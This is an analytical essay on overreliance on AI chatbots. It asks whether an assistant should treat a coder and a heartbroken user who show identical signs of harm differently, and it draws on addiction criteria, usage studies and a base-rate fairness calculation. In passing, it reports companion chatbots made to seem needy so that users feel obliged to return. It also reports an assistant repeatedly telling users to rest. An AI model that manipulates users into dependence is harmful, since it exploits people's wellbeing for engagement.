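# Consistent criteria for overreliance on AI assistants in work use and emotional use

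## What overreliance is and how assistants respond to it

Overreliance on an AI assistant is reliance that goes against the person's own interests. The assistants discussed here are general chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which help both with work, such as making a spreadsheet, and with emotional difficulties, such as a bereavement. Reliance means regularly using an assistant for something the person would otherwise do alone or with other people, and it need not be harmful. It becomes overreliance when people trust answers they should have checked, lose a skill, lose touch with friends or family, or can no longer control how much they use the assistant. Companies have built responses to overreliance into their products and lawmakers have begun to write rules about it, but they do not agree on what should trigger a response.

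Karin and Owen are two invented users. Karin is building software with an assistant, and Owen is talking to one about a breakup. Both stay up using it until 3 a.m. four nights a week, have missed obligations because of it, and have tried twice to cut down and failed. Should the assistant treat them differently?

Karin loses as much sleep as Owen does and let people down just as badly, even though she will have something to show for her nights and he may not. If the signs are identical, the type of use can matter only if it predicts something the signs leave out, or if the same message would help one of them and hurt the other. For instance, nights spent on a breakup might tend to end worse than nights spent on code. Both are questions of fact that the topic of a conversation can't settle.

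*Accros à ChatGPT ou Claude, ils rejoignent des groupes de parole* (Golberg, 2026) describes people who cannot stop using chatbots and have turned to Zoom meetings modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous for help that health systems hardly offer.

### Dependence, overreliance and addiction

"Overreliance" also has a narrower, technical sense, and mixing up the two senses causes much confusion. To prepare for a survey of 119 software engineers, *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates three ideas developed in older research on automation and behavioural addiction. Below is a condensed version of its comparison.

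| | Dependence | Overreliance (narrow sense) | Addiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Repeated, useful use that may weaken independent thinking over time | Trust beyond what the system can do | Compulsive use despite bad consequences |
| Control over use | Mostly intact | Partly reduced by misplaced confidence | Impaired |
| Awareness | The user generally knows, but may underestimate the extent | The user thinks the trust is justified | The user often misses or plays down the harm |
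| Motive | Usefulness, convenience, routine | Belief in the system's accuracy, less effort in deciding | Craving, regulation of mood, compulsion |
| Way back | A deliberate change of habit | A fresh look at what the system can and cannot do | Possibly behavioural or clinical support |
| Clinical status | Not a disorder | No clinical definition | Recognised in frameworks for behavioural addiction |

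"Reliance" is a plainer word than "dependence", and "compulsive use" is safer than "addiction" because it describes what a person does without diagnosing them. De Souza Santos and colleagues also say that researchers still dispute whether addiction frameworks fit AI.

Karin and Owen both show compulsive use, but neither is necessarily overreliant in the narrow sense. Karin may test every line of code the assistant writes, and Owen may ignore half of its advice. Conversely, an accountant who pastes an unchecked tax answer into a client's return and closes the laptop after five minutes is overreliant in the narrow sense but shows no loss of control.

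In everyday speech all of these people "rely too much on ChatGPT", but they need different things. Suggesting a break doesn't help the accountant, whose problem is a wrong belief about the software's accuracy, and Karin doesn't need a reminder that chatbots make mistakes, because she already knows this and checks. Even specialists have trouble separating the categories. The engineers' questionnaire counts using a language model to reduce restlessness as dependence, and feeling restless without one as addiction. de Souza Santos and colleagues accept that the three can occur together, but argue that researchers should still consider each separately. Overreliance in the broad sense is still a useful umbrella term, provided one asks each time which harm it refers to.

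### Three interventions and three triggers

Assistants respond to apparent overreliance in three main ways.

A break prompt suggests that the user pause. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) introduced ChatGPT's version, a pop-up question about whether "this is a good time for a break".

A wellbeing check is a question or remark from the assistant about how the user is doing, such as "You said you haven't slept much this week. How are you holding up?" In practice, it overlaps with the break prompt. Fortune (2026) collected cases of Claude telling people to rest, sometimes several times in one night, and quoted a user who often got this advice at about 8:30 in the morning.

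A reliance warning tells users that they may depend on the assistant too much, or points them to other people or sources. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a model answer to someone who would rather talk to AI than to people. The assistant replies that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

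Deciding what to say about overreliance is separate from deciding when to say it. Any of three kinds of trigger could prompt any of these messages, and the kind of trigger determines whether the assistant treats Karin and Owen the same way.

A type-of-use trigger starts an intervention because of what the person is using the assistant for. For example, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring an assistant to notify users whenever it detects that a conversation has moved from task support to emotional support. Owen would get this notice on his first evening, before anything had gone wrong, while Karin could code until dawn for a month without getting it.

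A time trigger starts an intervention after a set length of use, whatever the content. The nearest example is again ChatGPT's break reminder, which appears during long sessions. Such a trigger applies to both Karin and Owen, but also to someone who has happily spent a Sunday on their family tree and needs no warning.

An evidence-of-harm trigger applies only when there are signs of damage or lost control, whatever the assistant is used for. A rule based on lost sleep, missed obligations and failed attempts to cut down would apply to both people, but not to the family historian.

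Real rules often mix these types. OpenAI treats emotional reliance as worrying when a user seems attached to the model alone and their relationships with people, wellbeing or duties appear to suffer as a result. This definition requires evidence of harm, but covers only harm caused by attachment. Owen might well meet it, but Karin would not, because she has no feelings about the model, even though she has missed the same obligations.

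### How much use is emotional

Work use means using an assistant to get a task done, including study and private errands as well as paid work. Emotional use means turning to it for comfort, companionship, personal advice or talk about feelings. Based on company logs, emotional use appears to be a small share of all use of general assistants.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) began with about 4.5 million conversations, excluded content creation such as story writing, and used an automated system to find exchanges that people entered out of emotional or psychological need. These "affective" conversations made up 2.9% of the total. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. The definition is fairly broad, since it includes coaching, some of it about job searches.

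For ChatGPT, the standard reference is a 2025 study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues of more than 1.1 million conversations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite its main results: 28.8% practical guidance, 24.4% seeking information, 23.9% writing, and only 1.9% of messages about relationships or personal reflection. Programming accounts for just 4.2% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, so Karin is also in a minority on ChatGPT. The same study found that non-work messages had grown from 53% to more than 70% of usage, a finding that ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* put in its headline. "Non-work" there means unrelated to a job, so it includes recipes and visa questions as well as heartbreak.

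None of the newer figures repeats the earlier measurements exactly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that roughly 6% sought guidance on what the person should do in their own life. The definition has changed since 2025, so this figure is not evidence that emotional use has doubled. Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, and relationships 12%, or about 0.7% of all conversations. Among the 625 active ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues recruited, relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of conversation topics, and 84.4% of participants named productivity as their most frequent use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers personal accounts up to September 2026 but leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding product Codex, so it probably understates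 work use.

Counts based on public posts can differ greatly from company figures. *Brainrot* (2026) cites surveys, based mainly on anonymous Reddit posts, in which "personal support" reached 31% of usage. That category included organising one's life and finding a purpose, and people probably post more about uses that surprised or moved them than about having an email rewritten. Counts from Reddit are not always high, however. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025 on that forum, which is close to the company figures.

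A small share of messages can involve a large share of users. Shi and colleagues put emotional support at about 3% of interactions on general assistants, but cite a representative US survey in which around 25% of users said they had turned to AI for it at some point. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion ChatGPT users, and at a billion weekly users that rate would mean about 1.5 million people. OpenAI also published estimates for psychosis or mania and for suicide risk, but none for people who cannot stop working with the assistant, so these data don't show whether cases like Karin's or Owen's are more common.

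### Why many conversations are both kinds at once

All these percentages depend on classing each conversation as either work use or emotional use, but many are both. Shi and colleagues argue that people mostly come to emotional support by accident, while doing something else. A worker asks for help with a tense email and starts venting about the colleague who provoked it. Someone drafting an apology text reveals guilt about the fight, and a patient listing questions for the doctor turns out to be frightened. The assistant responds to the feeling as well as the task, and the person finds that pleasant and may begin the next conversation with the feeling.

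Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, found the same mixing of work and emotional use. They surveyed 202 heavy users, half of them on ChatGPT and half on Replika, an app sold as a companion, and interviewed 30. As the marketing would suggest, 13 of the 15 ChatGPT interviewees used it mainly as a tool or assistant, and 14 of the 15 Replika interviewees mainly wanted company. But about a third of the ChatGPT group had also found emotional support in it, and about half of the Replika group also used their companion for practical jobs such as writing or language practice. One man began asking ChatGPT general medical questions after his son was diagnosed with a chronic illness, and ended up confiding in it. The participants all spent more than three hours a week with a chatbot, so the proportions are weak evidence about casual users, but they do show that a product's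 label is a poor guide to how a given person uses it.

Chat histories also show the same people using an assistant for both tasks and companionship. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected complete ChatGPT records donated by 300 people and had a language model label the role the user gave the system. They labelled each exchange rather than each conversation because the role can shift partway through. The model labelled 47.6% of exchanges as advisor, 38.1% as assistant and 14.2% as companion. The companion figure is not a measure of emotional use, since roleplay was its largest topic, and the labels matched human judgment only 72% of the time. The share of participants with at least one companion exchange in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025, while more than 80% continued to use ChatGPT as an advisor and as an assistant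 every month. Most companion users were therefore also task users.

Giving a whole conversation one label hides any mix of uses within it. When a guidance conversation covered several subjects, Anthropic classified it by the most prominent one. In its 2025 study, Anthropic noted that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, and that human checkers struggled to sort cases cleanly. Some conversations under "counselling" came from people drafting clinical documents, which is work use on an emotional subject.

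Karin and Owen would be no easier to classify by type of use. At two in the morning, Karin may type that the app is the only thing in her life that is going well, and then go back to the bug. Owen may spend an hour wording a message about the lease he still shares with his ex with the assistant's help, which is a writing task. A trigger based on type of use could switch on and off several times for each of them before 3 a.m., even though the amount of sleep they lost would be the same.

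## Signs of harm that apply to any kind of use

Long before chatbots, psychologists had to decide when a harmless activity, such as online gaming, had become a problem for a particular person. Their criteria mostly describe effects on the person's life and depend little on the activity, so they apply fairly easily to both Karin's coding and Owen's talk about his breakup.

### The criteria for gaming disorder and Griffiths's six components

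The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder in the ICD-11, its current classification of diseases. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the disorder's three core features: the person has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continues despite negative consequences. The pattern typically lasts 12 months. It must also cause functional impairment, meaning significant damage to family life, education, work or another important area.

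Karin and Owen fit the criteria for gaming disorder almost equally well if "gaming" is replaced with "using an assistant". Both have tried to cut down and failed, both put the assistant ahead of sleep and obligations, and both carry on although they can see the results. The only criterion Owen may not meet is the 12-month duration, since his breakup could be a few weeks old. But that requirement is meant to prevent hasty diagnoses, and an assistant can ask Owen about his sleep without diagnosing him, so it would be odd to make it wait a year.

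The American manual, the DSM-5, lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more research. A person must meet at least five of its nine criteria within 12 months. These include loss of control and functional loss, but also preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, tolerance, escapism and lying about how much one plays. If only the number of criteria counts, someone could reach five with the last five alone, without having lost a job, a friend or control over the habit.

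Research on technology use relies heavily on a third list, by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. It has six components:

- salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour
- mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel
- tolerance: the person needs more of it to get the same effect
- withdrawal: the person feels bad when unable to do it
- conflict: it interferes with other parts of life
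- relapse: attempts to cut down fail

King and Delfabbro report the argument that any activity may count as potentially addictive if a person shows all six signs. In theory, the list therefore applies to any type of use.

In practice, whether the components apply to every kind of use depends on how researchers word them. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes a study of 318 posts by teenagers that found all six components. But salience there meant a deepening emotional attachment to the bots in place of people. Karin could never meet that definition, however much she thought about her program, whereas she and Owen could both meet the definition that Shen and colleagues use, which is close to Griffiths's own. Mood modification has a similar problem even in its original wording. Owen opened the chat to feel better, so he meets this criterion on the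 first evening, before anything has gone wrong. A checklist can therefore contain an unintended type-of-use trigger.

### High engagement and addiction

Some of these criteria also describe people who simply love what they are doing. Charlton and Danforth (2007), in *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing*, put questions about addiction to 442 players of an online game and used factor analysis to find which questions people tended to answer alike. The criteria fell into separate groups, which suggests that they don't all measure addiction. A summary of Charlton's work for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, lists conflict, withdrawal, relapse and behavioural salience (the activity crowds out others) as core signs of addiction. Tolerance, euphoria and cognitive salience (thinking about the activity a great deal) are more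 typical of high engagement.

Lehenbauer-Baum and Fohringer (2015), in *Towards classification criteria for internet gaming disorder*, reached a similar conclusion with German players of World of Warcraft. In their sample, 93.6% played at level 85, which takes commitment, but only 3.1% counted as addicted. Tolerance and cognitive salience did little to distinguish addicted players from committed ones. Addicted players spent more hours a week on the game, so time is of some use as a sign, but it isn't enough on its own because so many committed players are not addicted.

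The table applies the distinction to Karin and Owen. The entries for the last three criteria are additional suppositions about them.

| Criterion | Marks | Karin | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Addiction | Has missed obligations | Has missed obligations |
| Relapse | Addiction | Tried twice to cut down and failed | Tried twice to cut down and failed |
| Behavioural salience | Addiction | Codes when she would otherwise sleep | Talks when he would otherwise sleep |
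| Withdrawal | Addiction | Not known | Not known |
| Cognitive salience | High engagement | Thinks about the program in the shower | Goes over the conversations on the bus |
| Tolerance | High engagement | Takes on bigger and bigger features | Talks for longer each week |
| Euphoria | High engagement | Is thrilled when the program runs | Is flooded with relief when he feels understood |

If Karin had only the last three signs, slept well and kept her appointments, she would be an enthusiast, and a warning would be a nuisance. The same would be true of Owen if he found the conversations a great relief and thought about them often, but was asleep by eleven. Yet a test that only counted criteria would give each of them three points, the same score as someone with conflict, relapse and withdrawal.

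The distinction comes from a factor analysis of gamers' questionnaire answers, which shows which answers go together but not which ones predict harm. Withdrawal, for example, probably needs rethinking for work use, because a programmer who gets irritable during an outage may only be worried about a deadline. Conflict and relapse carry over better from gaming, because missed obligations are harmful in themselves and a failed attempt to cut down shows that the person wanted to use the assistant less.

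### The LLM-D12 and its two kinds of dependency

Most questionnaires about assistants give one score for how problematic someone's use is, but the one Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) built in *LLM-D12* gives two scores. They wrote 26 statements on four themes: how personally relevant the model feels, one-sided bonding with it, productivity, and over-reliance on it for decisions. Using answers from 526 people in the UK, they settled on two groups of statements and kept the 12 statements that worked best. Respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

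Six statements measure instrumental dependency, or relying on the model for decisions and mental tasks. Examples are "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" and "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy." The other six measure relationship dependency, or treating the model as a companion. These include "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" and "It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others."

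Yankouskaya and colleagues used half the sample to find the two groups of items and the other half to check them. A two-factor model fitted the answers far better than a one-factor model. Chi-square, which is larger when the fit is worse, was about 134 with two factors and 508 with one. The items within each scale also agreed well with each other. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.84 for instrumental dependency and 0.91 for relationship dependency.

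However, the two scales share about half their variance. The instrumental scale barely passed one standard test of whether two scales measure different things (0.504 to 0.503), but passed another more comfortably. In translation, *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) confirmed both factors with 386 Spanish users. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) did so with 387 Turkish users after dropping one statement about using the model solely as a tool.

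Yankouskaya and colleagues also gave their participants a short test of internet addiction, with questions such as how often they neglect household chores to spend more time online. Participants who scored higher on this test tended to score higher on both companion-like and instrumental dependency, but the link was significantly stronger for instrumental dependency. This suggests that loss of control goes with instrumental dependency too. Because the result is a correlation between self-reports about somewhat different things, it can't show that work use is more harmful than emotional use, but it makes it hard to assume that emotional use is more harmful.

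The LLM-D12 measures dependency rather than harm, and Yankouskaya and colleagues write that dependency does not necessarily indicate dysfunction. Only one of the 12 statements concerns control over time ("I use it sometimes without realizing how much time I spend immersed in it"), and none covers sleep, missed obligations or failed attempts to cut down. Two other candidate items about time were dropped during development, one because it fitted neither of the scale's two factors well. The other was one of seven items that failed an early statistical check. All seven were worded in reverse, so the problem may have been the phrasing rather than the subject.

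Karin is still awake at 3 a.m., but she might score quite low on both scales because she makes her own decisions, checks the code and has no feelings about the model. A widower who chats to an assistant every evening and sees his children every Sunday could get a high relationship score when nothing is wrong.

Tran and colleagues criticise the older single-score questionnaires because someone who uses a model intensively to be efficient and someone who uses it to cope with loneliness may get similar "problematic use" scores. This is a problem for anyone choosing how to help these two people, who needs to know how they differ. But for deciding whether either person needs help, similar scores are correct if they reflect similar harm. If they reflect only heavy use, neither person should have a high score.

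### The dispute over "ChatGPT addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, object to the idea of ChatGPT addiction. They counted at least four scales intended to measure it, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that new technologies have often set off moral panics and that researchers have treated everyday habits as illnesses before. Calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, and they judged that research on chatbots did not provide it. They fear unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of tools that benefit many people.

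Shen and colleagues gathered 794 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use and kept the 334 in which people described their own use. Of these, 197 mentioned symptoms. Salience appeared in 55.3% of the 197, conflict in 32.0%, relapse in 22.8% and withdrawal in 19.3%.

They also sorted the accounts into types. The largest group, with 125 cases, was absorbed in roleplay, and 86 people were attached to a chatbot as a companion. Another 13 compulsively asked open-ended questions, with no character or relationship involved, a pattern the researchers call an "Epistemic Rabbit Hole." Nine of the 13 mentioned symptoms, and six of those nine reported conflict with the rest of their lives, compared with about a third in the other two groups. None of the nine reported relapse. Nine people are far too few to rank the types by severity, but their accounts show that people can report these symptoms without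 being attached to the chatbot.

This only partly answers the sceptics. The researchers searched for posts about addiction, so everyone they found already believed they had a problem, as do the people in the Zoom support groups that Golberg describes. No clinician examined the people who wrote the posts. Salience, the most common symptom, may just be enthusiasm if it only means thinking about chatbots a lot. That leaves 63 accounts of conflict, which are good evidence that such cases exist but don't show how common they are.

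Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviews 48 publications and describes a clinical case. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on an idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. A time threshold might well have missed him, because two hours a day is not extraordinary. He could keep using the chatbot during treatment, but he and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the five lovers with two sisterly figures and leave out love themes. He improved over the next ten days. Vasiliu concludes that the evidence is limited and that the boundary between high engagement and addiction-like behaviour remains unclear. Neither the ICD-11 nor the DSM recognises a disorder of chatbot use.

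The latest contribution to the dispute is a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. Dolan (2026) reported on it for PsyPost on 2 December 2026, in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. The team asked what earlier researchers had measured when they wrote of "attachment" or "addiction". In classic attachment theory, for example, a bond has four functions: the person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore, and suffers when separated. By that definition, someone who likes a chatbot or uses it often is not necessarily attached to it.

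The review covers 12 original studies, two of them not yet peer-reviewed. It describes a wide spectrum of involvement but finds that the studies don't show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The records of the first literature search were lost, so the team verified each study afterwards, and the set is not exhaustive. These 12 studies, which cover robots, scripted chatbots and language models, also can't rule out addiction to assistants.

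The two sides agree about most of what an assistant would need to know. Dolan lists the signs of problematic use as losing control over the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and real-world harm. These are close to the ICD-11 list and to what Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues demand as proof. The two sides disagree about whether enough people show these signs severely enough to justify a diagnosis. An assistant can look for the signs without settling that question. The sceptics' worry still applies in another form, because a careless test would bother many people who are fine.

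### Should the type of use count?

Suppose an assistant can detect signs of harm to some extent. There are three serious arguments that it should also take into account that Owen's use is emotional and Karin's is not.

Attachment may carry risks of its own. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes chatbots whose makers programmed them to seem needy so that users feel obliged to come back every day. It also cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence on it, including withdrawal. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) suggests that intensive use may in rare cases contribute to psychotic symptoms in vulnerable people. Karin's code editor doesn't act needy, but a general assistant that discusses a breakup need not do so either, because neediness is a feature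 of certain products. If neediness causes the harm, removing it makes more sense than monitoring everyone who talks about their feelings.

Emotional users may also already be more vulnerable. *Uncovering the nexus between attitudes toward LLMs* found more reported depression and anxiety among users whose profile showed high relationship dependency. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of 37 studies by Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), found that emotional dependence on AI is associated with loneliness and anxious attachment. Losing the same nights to AI may well harm a lonely person more, since they have fewer friends around to notice. However, the review also linked compulsive use in general to loneliness and depression. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show which came first. When Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to personal or non-personal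 conversations, they found no significant effect. If loneliness is what makes people vulnerable, it is a better sign to look for than the topic of conversation, because people who use AI for programming can be lonely too.

The third argument is that work has outside checks. Karin can see whether her program runs, and she may have a manager, colleagues who review her code and a release date after which she should be able to stop working so late. Nobody reviews Owen's conversations, and he has no date by which he should be over his breakup. That difference is real, but the checks apply to Karin's software and not to Karin. A manager who sees a finished feature on Monday morning will probably thank her without knowing that she slept for three hours.

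Praise can make matters worse. Yankouskaya and colleagues describe a cycle in which quick results feel rewarding, people take on more work, and burnout may follow. In the study by Shen and colleagues, some rabbit-hole users had tried to convince themselves that they were being "productive", which is harder for Owen to do.

Treating the type of use as a sign of harm can also stigmatize emotional use. If an assistant responds to Owen's grief with a notice about dependence, he learns that grieving in front of it is suspect. He may stop, which could be a loss if the conversations were helping, or he may learn to disguise his grief as a request for help with a letter.

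Another is paternalism. Any unrequested advice about someone's habits is somewhat paternalistic, but the degree varies. If Owen has tried twice to cut down, an assistant that mentions his habit is supporting a wish he has already expressed. An assistant that steps in merely because he is talking about his ex is imposing its maker's view of what chatbots are for. If it also says nothing when Karin wrecks her sleep working on a product launch, it is in effect treating her reason for staying up as better than his.

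It is also hard to identify emotional users. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. A rule based on chat logs would therefore cover nearly all of these students, while one based on self-reports would miss most of the people it was meant for.

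Once the assistant has found signs of harm, the type of use can still affect what it says, though not whether it speaks up. Shen and colleagues looked at what people said had helped them recover. All four companion users who had tried making real connections found it helpful, but none of the three roleplayers who had tried it did. Substitutes such as drawing, writing stories or taking up a hobby helped in 18 of 19 roleplay accounts. The numbers are very small, but it makes sense that Owen might want to hear about friends and Karin about stopping points.

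### Type of use as a gate and as a prior

The type of use can affect that decision as a gate or as a prior. With a gate, the assistant examines only emotional use, or responds to emotional use even without other signs, and lets work use through whatever signs of harm it shows. With a prior, the assistant considers everyone's signs but starts from different odds for each type of use. If harm is more common among emotional users, the same sign is stronger grounds for concern in Owen's case than in Karin's. The arguments about attachment and loneliness, if convincing, are a reason to use a prior, but a gate needs much more justification.

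Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users. Of the 30,000 whose use is emotional, 5% are harmed, and of the 970,000 who use it for work, 0.5% are harmed. These invented rates deliberately make emotional use ten times as risky as work use.

That gives 1,500 harmed emotional users and 4,850 harmed work users, 6,350 in all. Although emotional use is much riskier, about three quarters of the harmed people are work users because there are so many more of them. With these group sizes, emotional users would make up most of the harmed only if their rate of harm were more than 32 times that of work users.

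We can compare three rules. The first flags every emotional user. The second applies a test of harm only to emotional users, and the third applies the same test to everybody. The test catches 60% of harmed people (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of unharmed people (its false alarm rate).

| Rule | Harmed people caught, of 6,350 | Unharmed people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
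| Flag all emotional users | 1,500 | 28,500 | 5% |
| Test emotional users only | 900 | 285 | 76% |
| Test everyone | 3,810 | about 9,937 | 28% |

The first gate identifies fewer than a quarter of the people who are harmed, and 19 out of 20 people it flags are unharmed. Testing everyone identifies two and a half times as many harmed people and flags about a third as many unharmed people.

Three quarters of the second gate's flags are right, but it achieves this by excluding 4,850 of the 6,350 people it should find. It is more tempting than the first gate because a company that judged its system only by the share of correct flags would be pleased with it.

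The result depends on the size of the groups. The 3% for emotional users resembles the share of conversations that are emotional, but Shi and colleagues cite a survey in which around 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support at some point. With 250,000 emotional users and the same rates of harm, flagging them all would catch 12,500 of 16,250 harmed people, but it would also flag 237,500 people who were fine. Testing everyone would catch 9,750, with about 9,838 false alarms. Flagging all emotional users can therefore catch more harmed people than testing does if the group is large enough, but only by treating a quarter of all users as suspects.

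### Two meanings of "consistent"

Testing everyone is consistent in the sense that a harmed person has a 60% chance of being flagged and an unharmed person a 1% chance, whatever they use the assistant for. But the likelihood that a flagged person has actually been harmed differs between work users and emotional users.

Among emotional users, the test correctly flags 900 people and wrongly flags 285, so a flag is right 76% of the time. Among work users, it correctly flags 2,910 and wrongly flags about 9,652, so a flag is right only 23% of the time. The test is equally good in both groups, but harm is rarer among work users, so there are far more unharmed people who can be wrongly flagged.

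It is easiest to see this in odds. The odds that a flagged person is harmed are

odds before the test × (sensitivity ÷ false alarm rate).

The second factor is 0.60 ÷ 0.01 = 60 for everyone. The odds before the test are 5 to 95 for emotional users and 0.5 to 99.5 for work users, about ten times lower. Multiplying by 60 gives roughly 3.2 to 1 for emotional users and 0.3 to 1 for work users, which correspond to the 76% and 23%. The results must differ whenever the starting odds differ and the second factor is the same.

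Making flags equally reliable for both groups requires treating the groups differently. If sensitivity stayed at 60%, the false alarm rate for work users would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for 76% of their flags to be correct. In practice, the assistant would require stronger signs of harm from Karin than from Owen, and stricter tests usually miss more people. If sensitivity for work users fell to 30%, the assistant would miss another 1,455 harmed people.

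Alternatively, one could loosen the test for emotional users until only 23% of its flags were correct. At the same sensitivity, its false alarm rate could then rise to about 10.5%. It would wrongly flag about 2,985 emotional users, up from 285, without benefiting anyone.

Even a better test can't avoid this unless it makes no mistakes. Researchers proved this in a debate about software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Some people wanted equal error rates for Black and white defendants, and others wanted a given risk score to mean the same for both. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, shows that a risk score can't satisfy both demands unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same rate of reoffending. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017)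 derives the same kind of conflict for yes-or-no predictions, using a formula equivalent to the one above.

An assistant can be "consistent" in two ways. It can respond the same way to the same signs, which gives equal error rates if the signs are equally informative in both groups. Or it can respond the same way to the same probability of harm, which makes flags equally reliable and allows the type of use to serve as a prior. People who argue about whether Karin and Owen deserve equal treatment may each have a different meaning in mind and think the other is being unreasonable.

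The better choice depends partly on what a flag leads to. If it leads to one friendly question about sleep, a wrong flag does little harm, and missing thousands of harmed work users seems worse than asking some contented programmers how they sleep. If it leads to something drastic, such as locking the account, flags should usually be right, and 23% is too low. That is a reason to require more evidence before locking anyone's account, but not necessarily to go by topic.

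A company also has to choose numbers for its prior. The 5% and 0.5% here are invented, and a company that replaces them with its own guesses may never find out that those guesses are wrong. If it looks harder for harm among emotional users, it will find more there, which will seem to confirm its guesses.

The choice matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose the assistant finds a second sign that is 20 times as common among harmed users as among unharmed ones, and unrelated to the first except through the harm itself. A flagged emotional user who also shows this sign has about a 98% chance of being harmed, and a flagged work user has about an 86% chance. The second sign therefore narrows the gap between the groups from 53 percentage points to 12 or 13. Karin and Owen have each lost sleep four nights a week, missed obligations and failed twice to cut down. These signs overlap, so the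 assistant can't simply multiply their ratios together, but with that much evidence about each person, even someone who favours a prior has little reason to ask Owen how he is doing and say nothing to Karin.

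## What is known about harm from work use and from emotional use

Researchers have not yet measured real harm rates that could replace the invented ones in the calculation above. Most studies measure average changes in loneliness, mood or dependence over a few weeks, not how many people are harmed. Researchers have also studied companionship much more than coding or writing, even though most people use general assistants mainly for tasks.

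### Two weeks without AI

The best evidence about ordinary, mostly practical use comes from an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants temporarily. Everyone had held an account for at least a month and had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for productivity. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and the other 319, the control group, to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers also checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices.

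The table shows how the 14-day group changed relative to the one-day group. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how spread out people's scores are.

| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | Yes |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
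| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No, narrowly |
| Time spent working | −0.045 | No |
| Emotional state and general well-being | No clear change | No |

A drop of 0.10 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. One person would hardly notice it, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of users. The participants saw more people but did not work measurably less, and the gap between the groups in daily social contact widened over the two weeks.

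Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces small everyday exchanges. If Karin asks her assistant a question she would once have taken to a colleague, she gets her answer sooner but misses the chat. People in the 14-day group described the reverse in 7.7% of their written answers, which mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help, such as a recipe, that they would otherwise have sought from AI. They described seeking more contact generally in 18.8% of answers and reported little or no change in their social lives in 42.3%.

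People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping. The amount of time they usually spent with AI each day made almost no difference (a coefficient of 0.002). This counts against time triggers, which would flag heavy daily users. The result isn't conclusive, because participants estimated their own daily time and nobody in the study used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day. People who opened accounts early may also differ in other ways from people who opened them later.

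The experiment doesn't isolate work use, because participants gave up all AI use at once and only a fifth of them had never used AI for social purposes. Their conversations with AI were rarely about relationships or personal reflection, so most of what they gave up was probably practical help. But the experiment can't show which part of their AI use had kept them lonelier.

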